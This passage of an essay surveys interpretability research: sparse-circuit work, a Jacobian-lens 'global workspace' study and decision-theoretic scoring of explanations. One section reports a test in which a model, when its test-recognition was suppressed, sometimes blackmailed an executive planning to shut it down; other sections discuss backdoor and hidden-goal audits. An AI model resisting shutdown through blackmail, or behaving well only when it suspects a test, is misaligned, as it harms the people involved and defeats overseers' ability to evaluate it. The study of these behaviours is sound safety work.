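The first measure tests explanations of features. Suppose a researcher proposes that a feature is active on words that follow a single quotation mark. Someone else, or another model, uses only this explanation to predict how active the feature is at each word of a text. The researcher then replaces the real activations with the predicted ones and runs the rest of the model. If *L* is the model's usual error in predicting text and *L*′ is its error with the predicted activations, then *L*′ − *L* is the error added by relying on the explanation.

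Unlike an SAE's approximation error, this measure depends on whether the mistakes matter to the model's performance. The test can be demanding even in an easier version that doesn't require anyone to say what the features mean. In an undated forum post, Lucius Bushnaq estimated that replacing the activations at a single layer with an SAE's approximation usually makes the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

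The second measure tests circuits. The researcher disables everything outside the proposed circuit, and if the model can still do the task, the circuit is sufficient. If disabling only the circuit ruins performance, the circuit is also necessary. Such checks matter because researchers can find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights.

A circuit can pass both tests while the description of its parts is wrong. Causal scrubbing, a stricter method, tests the description by swapping in activations from other inputs that the description treats as equivalent. For example, if a neuron only records whether a string opened with a single or a double quotation mark, swapping in its value from another string that opened with the same mark should not change the model's performance.

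Gao admits that the strongest metrics researchers can devise give every existing technique a score of "precisely zero", so researchers have to use weaker metrics and gradually make them stricter. They may have little incentive to do this, because a stricter test can require more work for a result that looks no more impressive than an older one. Gao proposes that the field give more credit for rigour.

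Nanda's team could fairly reply that this happened with SAEs, when researchers kept improving a metric without knowing how good it had to be. Gao's measures are better than approximation error because a false explanation is more likely to fail them. But they still don't show whether the thing explained was worth explaining, and they measure an explanation's faithfulness more than what people come to believe.

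### Circuits in sparse models

Gao's best evidence that such measures can guide research is his own team's work at OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make models that would be easier to understand from the start. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, nearly every weight is non-zero, so each neuron interacts with many others. The team trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero.

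They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still do the task to a fixed standard. It disabled every other component by freezing its activation at its average over the training data. The researchers measured a circuit's size by counting the connections between its components.

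At any level of task performance, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuits' components severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but worse models, while making the model larger improved the trade-off.

Small circuits aren't necessarily understandable, so the researchers also chose three that looked simple and worked through them by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for closing strings has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another records which type it is. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the type from the second.

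Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over the preceding text, and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. An average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would close a nested list with only one bracket if the list was long enough. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers also made the model close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it.

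Nanda's team asks for exactly this kind of prediction from explanatory projects. The experiment would struggle to qualify as pragmatic interpretability only because the way a small model counts brackets doesn't affect anyone's safety.

In his post, Gao compares this work with a well-known circuit from 2022 for identifying indirect objects, such as the name that should follow "When Ann and Tom met, Tom gave a book to". That circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, and it left out the layers between them. Gao says his team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The OpenAI team's test was also slightly stricter, because it froze disabled components at their average over all the training data. The 2022 researchers used the average over examples of the task, which can leave in information that all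 the examples share.

As Gao acknowledges, the earlier researchers were explaining an existing model, while his team trained new ones to be interpretable. He doesn't think this ruins the comparison, because he guesses that his methods can be extended to existing models. But most of the improvement could come from the new models being easier to study. The 16-fold difference is better evidence, since his team used the same tasks and the same search on sparse and dense models. However, it measures the benefit of sparse training, not progress in explaining dense models.

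In a first attempt to close this gap, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

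The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They hope to eventually build interpretable models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and to look for patterns that also appear in larger models. They also suggest training a bridged sparse model on one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, which would look a lot like a pragmatic project.

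Explaining a circuit for one task is also much easier than explaining the whole model. The main parts of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the task uses 9. Those of the bracket circuit have about 1,500, and the researchers doubt they could have traced it without knowing the task in advance. In his post, Gao says that randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally much less interpretable than those in the chosen circuits.

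Later work is somewhat more encouraging. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights in several models, including a sparse one trained on code, and found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be explained one at a time, which was not true of dense models. But explaining many weights separately does not yet explain how they work together.

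### A workspace inside language models

A project at Anthropic offers a test of whether knowledge leads to uses, because its central finding is about how language models work in general. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) draws on global workspace theory from neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly without awareness. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared workspace that many of these processes can read. The researchers asked whether language models have representations that play a similar role, and took no position on whether models have experiences.

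They began with one property of the workspace, that people can put its contents into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect what the model is likely to say, either immediately or later. If *h*ₗ,ₜ is the activation vector at layer *l* and position *t*, and *z*ₛ is the vector at the final layer at the same or a later position *s*, they compute

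*J*ₗ = average of ∂*z*ₛ / ∂*h*ₗ,ₜ

over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 samples of text. Multiplying an activation vector by *J*ₗ, and then applying the model's usual last step for choosing words, gives a ranked list of words. Averaging over many texts matters because a representation might lead to a word in one context for some peculiar reason, and the researchers wanted those that dispose the model to say the word in general.

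The lens revealed intermediate steps that the model never wrote down. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed a similar unwritten step, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

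To check that these directions were special, the researchers obtained representations of the unspoken concepts another way and split each into the part readable with the lens and the rest. The readable part typically made up only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the rest. When they also stopped the concept from re-entering the readable part later, swapping the rest changed the answer in only 6% of trials.

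Much of what the model does bypasses this workspace. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace while the model was processing a Spanish passage, it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Removing the most active workspace directions reduced performance on multi-step reasoning to near zero but left performance on multiple-choice questions almost unchanged.

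Anthropic invited outside experts to respond, and *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects their responses. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific theory, call the finding a landmark but point out differences from the brain, such as the near absence of activity sustained by feedback.

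Nanda, who also contributed, separates the paper's scientific claim, that models store intermediate steps in a kind of working memory, from its practical claim that the J-lens is useful. He finds the scientific claim "by far the most interesting" and is convinced by it, but is only "somewhat persuaded" by the practical one. He and two collaborators reproduced some of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because of mistakes or because the model was weaker. The test of multi-step factual recall was inconclusive because swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step.

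### What the finding has been good for

Gurnee and colleagues also report practical uses in the same paper. They applied the lens to a test in which Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, can blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the workspace before the model had written anything. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 normal runs, but it did in 13 of 180 runs when the researchers suppressed the directions for words like these. This suggests that it had behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

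Nanda is more cautious about this experiment. Suppressing the words may just stop the model from writing that it is in a test, and what it writes affects what it does next. He still expects some real effect, but the experiment can't show how much of it comes from the model recognizing the test without saying so.

The researchers also used the theory to design a training method. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, training it to say better things when interrupted should change how it behaves when nobody interrupts. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, and its behaviour improved in ordinary conversations too. Removing the new representations undid most of the improvement. This is the paper's clearest example of an idea about how models work leading to a new technique, though Nanda thinks other theories could have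 suggested the same method.

Others can also use the lens. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced open code and a public demonstration on open-weight models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* guides readers through a small reproduction. Nanda wants to try the lens when auditing Google's Gemini models. He expects it to lead investigators to hypotheses they would otherwise miss, but also to produce false alarms and to be no help in some investigations.

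Someone who judges research by knowledge can already count the project as a success because of the swapping experiments. The case for it is weaker if the standard is action, since the case studies are promising but there is not yet much evidence that auditors make better decisions with the lens than without it. The project also gives less support to ambitious interpretability because, as Nanda points out, the lens mainly shows which variables a model stores, not how it computes them. The researchers learned something general about language models without fully understanding any of them.

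### Whether a person could hold it all

Full understanding may be impossible. Another commenter under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asks what Gao means by ambitious interpretability and argues that every plausible answer describes a goal that is either unattainable or not very ambitious.

Suppose the goal is for someone to be able to answer any question about a model without handing the question to another system. The commenter thinks this is hopeless because the world is very detailed, AI models take in much of that detail, and "a human can't contain all of it".

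Even if Gao only required a person to answer one question at a time, and let them look up the relevant details, they would still need to understand the rest of the model to be certain of an answer. They would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it.

He could then give up certainty and ask only for answers much more reliable than those from pragmatic methods. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this, but points to obstacles found in practice. When a researcher disables one component of a model, others can make up for it, and some attention heads work against the answer the model eventually gives. The commenter also sees no reason to call the goal ambitious instead of pragmatic if it is this modest.

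The commenter likes most of the projects Gao describes, thinks many of them are more likely than pragmatic methods to apply to very different future systems, and suspects that the two of them would agree about what to do. But they object mainly to justifying the work by the benefits of something that is probably impossible.

The argument is convincing against full understanding in the literal sense. Gao says it might not be possible, and Gao and colleagues concede that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Gao argues that full understanding would be valuable enough to justify the attempt. But that value can't justify an attempt that is certain to fail, so his argument also depends on partial results being valuable.

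The second step of the argument is weaker than it looks when the question is narrow. The researchers who studied the sparse models disabled everything outside a circuit, and the model could still do the task. This gave them good evidence that the circuit was enough for the inputs they tested, and they didn't have to understand the rest of the network to get it. They couldn't extend this to all inputs, and some components did other things on other inputs. Another reader asked whether researchers might find a good explanation for every small region of a model's inputs but none that covers them all. If so, a person could learn a great deal about a model one region at a time and never have the complete account that Gao hopes for.

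The weaker aim also differs from pragmatic interpretability in that someone who pursues it can still judge a circuit by whether it is simple and survives strict tests, without asking whether it helps with a safety problem. People who take the two approaches might choose the same project and disagree about whether it had succeeded.

The objection is much weaker against Bau's argument, because both of his goals allow for partial success. Chess players can learn a concept from AlphaZero without understanding the whole program, and answering the scientific questions that interest him, such as what a belief is, doesn't require anyone to memorise a model's weights.

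## How decision theory values an explanation

Gao wants explanations that survive strict tests, and Nanda's team wants results on proxy tasks. Both approaches produce a score, which is hard to interpret without knowing the best achievable score. Hullman thinks the recent calls for practical interpretability research leave this out.

Suppose researchers show auditors SAE features to help them spot models trained on toxic text, and the auditors' accuracy hardly improves. The features may be useless, but the task may also have been so easy that the auditors needed no help, or so hard that nobody could have done much better. The auditors may also have been aiming at something other than what the researchers scored. Hullman points out that a one-line description of this task could fit a dozen different tasks, depending on what the auditors see, how the researchers score their answers and how common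 toxic training is.

The complaint is only partly fair. Many of the proxy tasks that Google DeepMind describes are specific, and Orgad and colleagues' checklist asks researchers to identify an audience and a concrete action, and to compare their method with standard baselines. These criteria help a researcher choose a task and a baseline to beat, but they don't establish the largest possible gain. A method that beats prompting by two points might therefore have achieved nearly all of that gain or almost none of it.

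*Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, comes closer to what Hullman wants. Its checklist includes whether a paper defines its goal in technically precise terms, with the intended use and the people involved in mind. Its example is research on counterfactual explanations, which looks for the smallest feasible change to an input that would alter the prediction. Hullman wants researchers to go further and specify the whole decision that an explanation is supposed to help with.

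### The parts of a decision problem

*The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2025) introduces the idea with the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The table shows this example beside Hullman's audit.

| Part | Umbrella | Toxic-data audit |
|---|---|---|
| State *s*: the unknown fact that matters | Rain or no rain | Toxic training data or not |
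| Action *a*: what the person can do | Take the umbrella or leave it | Flag the model or not |
| Signal *v*: what the person sees first | Clouds, temperature | A prompt, the model's continuation, and its top SAE features with descriptions |
| Payoff *u*(*a*, *s*): how good each action is in each state | −100 for getting wet, −50 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day, otherwise 0 | 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one |
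| Information model *p*(*v*, *s*): how signals and states go together | How often each kind of sky comes with rain | How often each kind of signal comes from each kind of model |

The right decision can change with the payoffs even when the signal stays the same. If *p* is the chance of rain, the expected loss is 100*p* from leaving the umbrella and 50(1 − *p*) from taking it, so the person should take it when *p* is above one in three. If both mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be one in two.

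Researchers can also change the state to bring a task closer to a practical goal. Hullman suggests an audit in which the unknown state is whether a repair based on the SAE findings would make the model less toxic on tests not used to design the repair.

Once these parts are fixed, one can calculate how well an ideal agent would do. This agent knows the information model, updates its probabilities correctly when it sees a signal, and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. It still makes mistakes, because a signal usually leaves some uncertainty. With no signal, it has to choose one action for every case:

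*R*(∅) = max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

This is the prior-only baseline. E stands for the average over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. With a signal *V*, the agent can choose a different action for each value *v* that it sees, and its expected payoff is the benchmark:

*R*(*V*) = average over *v* of { max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *v*] }

The value of information is the difference, *R*(*V*) − *R*(∅). It can't be negative, since the agent is free to ignore the signal.

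### A worked audit

Suppose that developers trained 30% of models on bad data, and that an auditor has to say which ones. The payoff is accuracy. The auditor also has a readout of each model's internals, which fires with probability 0.8 if the training data were bad and 0.2 if they were not. Out of 100 models, one would expect these numbers:

| | Readout fires | Readout is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
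| Bad data | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Clean data | 14 | 56 | 70 |

Without the readout, the auditor's best policy is to call every model clean, which is right for 70 of the 100 models, so the baseline is 0.70. With the readout, the auditor should flag the 38 models on which it fires, because 24 of them are bad, and pass the other 62, because only 6 of them are bad. This policy is right for 24 + 56 = 80 models, so the benchmark is 0.80. The value of information is the difference, 0.10.

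Now suppose that real auditors score 0.70 without the readout and 0.73 with it, a gain of 0.03 out of a possible 0.10. The readout contains information that the auditors aren't using, so it makes sense to change how researchers present it or to train the auditors. If the benchmark had been 0.73, the auditors would already have been using all the useful information in the readout, and only a better readout could have helped them.

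The value of a readout also depends on how common bad models are and how serious each kind of error is. If only 10 in 100 models were bad, the readout would fire for 8 bad models and 18 clean ones. A model that set it off would still probably be clean, so an auditor who wanted to be accurate should ignore the readout and pass every model, and its value would fall to zero. But if missing a bad model were five times as serious as a false alarm, the auditor should again flag every model that set off the readout. Counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 5, this would reduce the total harm per 100 models from 50 to 28. A researcher who reports only that the readout "helps auditors" leaves out the facts needed to judge that claim.

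The example also illustrates what Hullman considers a common flaw in user studies. Researchers often give participants one scoring rule, or none, and analyse the results with another. Auditors asked to catch as many bad models as possible could reasonably flag all 100, but their accuracy would be only 0.30. Hullman therefore wants researchers to tell participants at least the possible states, the available actions, the scoring rule and the prior probability of each state.

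### Theoretic, human-complementary and behavioural value

Guo and colleagues use these benchmarks to ask whether a task contains useful information that an explanation could help reveal, whether people already use that information, and whether the explanation improves their decisions. They answer each question with a separate quantity.

The theoretic value of explanation is *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅), where *X* is everything known about the case, such as a patient's chest X-ray. It measures how much an ideal agent can gain by looking at individual cases. If it is small, the agent would do nearly as well treating every case alike, and the task is poorly suited to testing explanations. Researchers can divide the theoretic value into the part that an explanation *Z* conveys by itself, *R*(*Z*) − *R*(∅), and a remainder, *R*(*X*) − *R*(*Z*), that people can get only from the case, though the explanation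 may help them find it.

The human-complementary value is *R*(*X*) − *R*(*H*), where *H* stands for the decisions that people make without the explanation. *R*(*H*) is how well an ideal agent could do with only those decisions as information. It therefore measures how much information the decisions contain, and people themselves may perform much worse. Auditors who always gave the wrong answer would score zero, but *R*(*H*) would be 1, because an ideal agent would reverse their answers.

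In the worked audit, suppose that auditors who read only the models' outputs flag 80% of the bad models and 20% of the clean ones, which makes them as accurate as the readout. If they make their mistakes on the same models as the readout does, the readout adds nothing to their decisions. If their mistakes are independent of the readout's, an ideal agent with access to both should flag a model only when both point to bad data. It would then be right 86.4% of the time, so the readout would add 0.064. Two tools that look equally good when researchers test them alone can therefore differ a lot in how much they help a particular group of people.

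Guo and colleagues illustrate the calculation with the example of using chest X-rays to decide whether to perform a biopsy. They approximated doctors' decisions by applying fixed rules to the radiology reports. An ideal agent that already had these decisions could gain about 0.12 more from the X-rays, but the explanations by themselves provided little of this gain. To help doctors, the explanations would mostly have to help them read the X-rays.

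People sometimes know things that aren't in the data. For example, a doctor may have spoken to the patient. Researchers can detect this by checking whether an ideal agent does better with both the case data and the human decisions than with the case data alone. If so, they should use the agent's score with both as the ceiling.

The behavioural value of explanation is the change in people's average payoff when they see the explanation. To measure it, researchers randomly assign people to see the case and the model's prediction with or without the explanation. The researchers may also need a statistical model to adjust for individual differences and trial order. The value can be negative, because an explanation can mislead people.

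The auditors' gain can also be larger than the theoretic value. In the worked example, auditors who guess at random score 0.50. If the readout raises their score to 0.75, they gain 0.25, although the signal is worth only 0.10 to an ideal agent. Guo and colleagues regard such a result as a sign of a badly designed task. Just telling the auditors that most models are clean could have raised their score to 0.70.

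Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* recommends checking that the theoretic value is high, and then that the human-complementary value is high, before running an experiment on people. Researchers then compare the experiment's result with both values. The first check needs only a set of cases with known answers, so it could spare researchers an experiment in which no explanation could have made much difference.

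The framework suits findings and explanations better than it suits interventions, because a signal helps a developer choose among existing options, whereas a steering vector adds a new one. Google DeepMind cites a case in which the best way to alter Claude Sonnet's behaviour was a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, although the researchers understood very little of the model's internals. One could still use decision theory to score such a vector, by adding it to the list of actions and calculating how much the best available payoff rises, but the result would not be a value of information.

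### Why an ideal agent needs no explanation

Much of the software that explains predictions takes a case *x* and the model's prediction *ŷ* and computes an explanation from them, *z* = *E*(*x*, *ŷ*). For example, *z* might be a list of the words in a review that most affected the prediction. Proposition 1 in the paper by Guo and colleagues implies that such an explanation is worth nothing to an ideal agent who already has the case and the prediction:

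*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*)

The proof has two steps:

1. An agent who sees *x*, *ŷ* and *z* can ignore *z*. So the left side is at least as large as the right.
2. An agent who sees only *x* and *ŷ* can work out *z*, because it knows the procedure *E*. Seeing *z* therefore doesn't change the probabilities it assigns to the state: *p*(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = *p*(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*). It chooses the same action and expects the same payoff, so the right side is at least as large as the left.

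The paper derives this from a theorem by David Blackwell. If someone can produce one signal from another without learning anything more about the state, the new signal is never worth more than the original. Economists call the new signal a garbling of the old one, even when it is much easier to read. The same argument applies to the prediction if the agent knows the model, because the agent could then compute *ŷ* from *x*. *R*(*X*) can therefore serve as the upper limit for the case, the prediction and the explanation together.

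Step 2 of this result assumes an agent who can work out everything that follows from what it sees. People often can't. A doctor with an X-ray has every pixel but still doesn't know the probability of disease that the pixels imply. An explanation of this kind can only be valuable if it helps people whose attention, knowledge and time are limited. Hullman thinks the result may explain why some people have said that explanations are pointless.

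Guo and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Some people overlook or misread parts of the case. An explanation can help them if they can see how it relates to the answer more easily than they can see how the case does. Others have the right probabilities but don't reliably choose the best action. An explanation might show them when to trust the model, because they can compare what the model relied on with what they think is relevant. Someone who knew nothing about the cases or the model couldn't make that comparison, and could benefit only from an explanation that directly gave them information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count such probabilities as explainable AI.

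Under this account, an explanation's usefulness depends on its reader in ways a formal score can miss. Suppose people read a note that a model is right only 60% of the time. The note is the same for every case, so it can't help them tell one case from another. But if it led them to rely on knowledge that the model lacks, it could improve their decisions more than a detailed explanation would.

A commenter under Hullman's post describes a case where the payoff seems wrong. An AI counsellor correctly predicts that a student is likely to regret studying physics and advises her against it. The explanation is that the physics department mistreats women, and some students who read it enrol out of indignation. If researchers score decisions by later regret, the explanation has made their decisions worse, although the students may have good reasons to want the explanation and to enrol. Hullman agrees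 that a fuller account should cover decisions with misspecified payoffs, and says the paper's last paragraph deals with this.

### When the unknown is the model itself

Hullman concludes from Proposition 1 that the ceiling is "a property of the task, not the specific method", because an explanation can at best help people extract information already implicit in the model's inputs and outputs. This is correct when the model is fixed and the unknown is a fact about the case, such as whether a patient is ill. An auditor has a different problem, because they don't know which model they are facing. The following argument uses Guo and colleagues' definitions but is not taken from their work.

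A readout of a model's internals depends on the model as well as on the input and output, so we should write it as *z* = *E*(*x*, *ŷ*, *m*), where *m* is the model. If everyone knows *m*, it is part of the procedure and the proof still holds. But if the auditor is trying to find out *m*, step 2 fails, because two models can give the same output with different activations, so the auditor can't work out *z* from *x* and *ŷ*.

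In the extreme case, the auditor from the worked example faces one of two candidate models that answer every test input alike. Reading any number of these answers has no value, because the probability of bad training stays at 0.3 and the best possible accuracy stays at 0.70. The readout from the model's internals still fires at different rates for the two models, so it raises the best possible accuracy by 0.10, to 0.80.

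Orgad and colleagues raise a practical version of this when they ask whether anyone can audit a model for backdoors through black-box testing alone. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, and without the trigger the model may act just like a clean one. The calculation partly supports their doubts, as well as Gao's claim that internals can settle questions about scheming that behaviour leaves open, but only if the models differ on some untested input. If they gave the same output to every possible input, the difference between them wouldn't affect users, and it could matter only for some other reason, such as whether the developer had a right to the data. If their outputs do differ, an auditor might find the difference by trying more inputs, so internals are most valuable when the trigger is hard to guess.

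Adding the model's weights to the signal restores Proposition 1. Anyone who can run the readout has access to the weights, and because the readout is a function of the weights and the input, an ideal agent could study the weights directly and wouldn't need it. However, this makes the ceiling much less informative. It now applies to an agent with unlimited computing power who knows exactly how training data shape a network, and a real auditor could fall far short of it with any tool. For most purposes, a more useful quantity is *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) − *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*), which is how much the readout adds to the inputs and outputs. It also quantifies the question behind Google DeepMind's method minimalism, which is whether looking inside the model adds anything to black-box methods.

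The 0.80 also depends on the readout's error rates, which researchers have to measure on models whose training they know about. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) raises a similar objection to pragmatic interpretability, that success on a proxy task may have an explanation that doesn't carry over to the real target. For example, the readout may fire in the laboratory because all the bad models there learned from the same website. The measured rates of 0.8 and 0.2 would then not apply to a model that learned from other sources.

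### The SAE audit

Guo and colleagues tried out their framework on an audit of this kind, inspired by the hidden-goal experiment of Marks and colleagues. They trained two transformers on a public collection of online comments, one with the toxic comments and one without. They assigned each test comment at random to one of the two models, which wrote a continuation. They also trained an SAE with 8,192 features and had Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, describe each feature briefly. The task was to judge whether the model had been trained on toxic comments, given the comment, the continuation and one to five of the most important features.

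Qwen3-14B also simulated the human auditors by answering yes or no, so no people took part as auditors. The table shows how much the model's accuracy rose when it received the features.

| Features shown | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

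For an ideal agent, the value of the features rose as their number increased to three, then levelled off. Three features alone supplied about 96% of the theoretic value and more than half of the human-complementary value. Guo and colleagues conclude that the simulated auditor left much of the available information unused, and they suggest improving this with interventions such as training.

The fourth and fifth features improved the language model's accuracy even though they added almost no value for an ideal agent. This is to be expected if explanations work by helping limited readers, since a reader who misses a clue the first time may notice it when another feature repeats it. But the descriptions were written by the same language model that judged them, and human auditors might find them harder or easier to use.

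The experiment also does not meet Hullman's own standard for studies with users. The instructions to Qwen3-14B gave neither the prior probability of toxic training nor a scoring rule. Qwen3-14B was asked whether the model was "toxic/harmful", which is slightly different from whether it had learned from toxic comments. The instructions also opened by casting Qwen3-14B as a security analyst only when features were provided. This opening probably doesn't explain the gains, because it was the same with one feature as with five, and one feature made no difference.

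A more basic problem is that the paper applies the same ceiling to the audit as to its other examples, even though the audit doesn't meet an assumption behind it. The proof of Proposition 1 assumes that an explanation is a function of the case and the prediction. In the audit, the researchers assigned comments to models at random, so no one can tell from a comment alone which model received it. If the SAE features are as valuable as the paper reports, that information must come from the models' activations.

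Guo and colleagues estimate the ceiling in a way that makes this hard to see. Almost every text in a dataset is unique, so an agent who had memorised the dataset would appear perfect. To avoid this, their algorithm first sorts the explanations into clusters of similar ones. It then sorts the cases into smaller clusters within each combination of explanation cluster and prediction, and accepts a grouping only if the agent does about equally well on two halves of the data. Anyone who knows a case's cluster therefore also knows its explanation's cluster, so the estimated value of the comments includes whatever the SAE features reveal about the model. The ceiling depends partly on the readout, and a better readout could raise it, contrary to Hullman's claim that the ceiling depends only on the task.

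Guo and colleagues also warn that the ceiling is guaranteed to hold only if study participants see the same simplified signals that the researchers used to estimate it. The instructions to Qwen3-14B had places for the full comment and full continuation, which may contain clues that the clusters discard. The gap between its score and the ceiling therefore only roughly measures how much information it failed to use.

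Finally, the audit had many test comments but only one model of each kind. Any consistent difference between the two networks would help an auditor tell them apart, whether or not it was related to toxicity. To learn whether SAE features reveal toxic training in general, researchers would have to train many models of each kind and test the auditors on models not used to estimate the probabilities.

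## Whether beliefs and actions can be scored on one scale

Guo and colleagues attributed Qwen3-14B's shortfall from the ceiling in the SAE audit to information it had failed to extract. But the model answered only yes or no, so its probabilities might have been right and its threshold for answering yes wrong. Asking for a probability as well could have helped distinguish these explanations.

Hullman recommends asking for both beliefs and actions. She says decision theory connects action-based evaluation to belief-based evaluation "rather than substituting one for the other". Whether that is true depends on how the researcher scores the beliefs. The simplest rule credits a belief only for its effect on one decision, but a better method exists.

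### Scoring a belief by the action it recommends

Guo and colleagues start from any payoff *u*(*a*, *s*), where *a* is an action and *s* is the unknown state. A person states a probability *p*. The researcher works out which action would be best if *p* were correct, calls it *a**(*p*), and gives the person whatever that action earns in the true state:

*û*(*p*, *s*) = *u*(*a**(*p*), *s*)

In the umbrella example, the threshold for taking the umbrella was a one-in-three chance of rain. Someone who says 0.4 therefore loses nothing if it rains and 50 if it stays dry. Someone who says 0.2 loses 100 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry.

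This is a proper scoring rule, which means that no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. Someone who believes *q* and reports it gets the payoff of the action with the highest expected payoff given *q*. Any other report leads to an action whose expected payoff given *q* is no higher. Guo and colleagues take their definition of a decision task from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics*, and they cite Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005) on the need for proper rules.

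Sometimes the action is to state a belief. For example, Guo and colleagues write the hidden-goal experiment as a decision problem in which the investigator scores 1 for naming the right bias in the training data.

### Two auditors who make the same mistake

In the worked audit, where 30% of models were bad, the readout fired for 24 bad models and 14 clean ones. When it fires, an auditor should therefore believe the model is bad with probability 24/38, or about 0.63, and an auditor who wants to be accurate should flag it.

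Suppose Maria says 0.45, Omar says 0.63, and neither flags the model. Both also correctly pass the models for which the readout gives no signal, so they pass every model. Despite their different beliefs, each is right 70% of the time, which they could have achieved without the readout.

| | Belief when the readout fires | Accuracy if they had acted on their beliefs | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
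| Maria | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Omar | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

An ideal agent would score 0.80, so each auditor loses 0.10. Maria's entire loss comes from forming the wrong belief, which in Hullman's terms means she failed to get the information from the readout. Omar got the information but failed to apply it, so his entire loss comes from not acting on the right belief. A clearer display might help Maria, but it wouldn't help Omar, who needs someone to tell him to flag any model that is more likely bad than not.

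*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) divides such losses more finely. Omar's is an optimization loss, because he chose the wrong action for his belief. Maria's could be any of three kinds:

- Prior loss: she started from the wrong base rate. If she thought that only 17% of models were bad and then reasoned perfectly, she would arrive at 0.45.
- Receiver loss: she had trouble reading the signal. If she misread the display about a quarter of the time and made proper allowance for it, 0.45 would be the right belief when she thought it had fired.
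- Updating loss: she started from 30% and read the display correctly, but treated a firing readout as about twice as likely for a bad model as for a clean one, when it is four times as likely.

A researcher can't use her answer of 0.45 to distinguish these. To do that, they would have to ask for her estimate before she sees the readout, and then ask what the readout showed.

Omar may not have made a mistake. If he thinks a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss, he is right to pass a model with a 63% chance of being bad. In a blog post, Jessica Hullman warns that any test of where people lose performance is also a test of whether they understood the task. She and a co-author examined 46 papers on decisions made with AI assistance and set aside 11 in which the researchers had no ground truth or only wanted to describe behaviour. Only 6 of the other 35 gave participants enough information to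 work out the best decision. In the rest, a participant who seemed biased may have been solving a different problem from the one the researchers had in mind.

### When a wrong belief costs nothing

The rule built from accuracy gives 1 to anyone whose probability is on the correct side of 0.5 and 0 to everyone else. An auditor who says 0.51 each time the readout fires therefore scores the same as one who says 0.99, even though 0.99 is much too high. It would mean that only about one in a hundred of these models is clean, when the true figure is 14 in 38.

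Such a rule is proper but not strictly proper. Under a strictly proper rule, every report other than the honest one scores worse in expectation. The accuracy rule gives Omar no reason to misreport his belief, but it also gives him no reason to choose between 0.55, 0.63 and 0.95. Hullman says a proper scoring rule ensures the right incentives for people to report what they believe, which is too strong unless the rule is strictly proper. A researcher can still compare Omar's 0.63 with the correct answer, but can't assume the reward made him think about it carefully.

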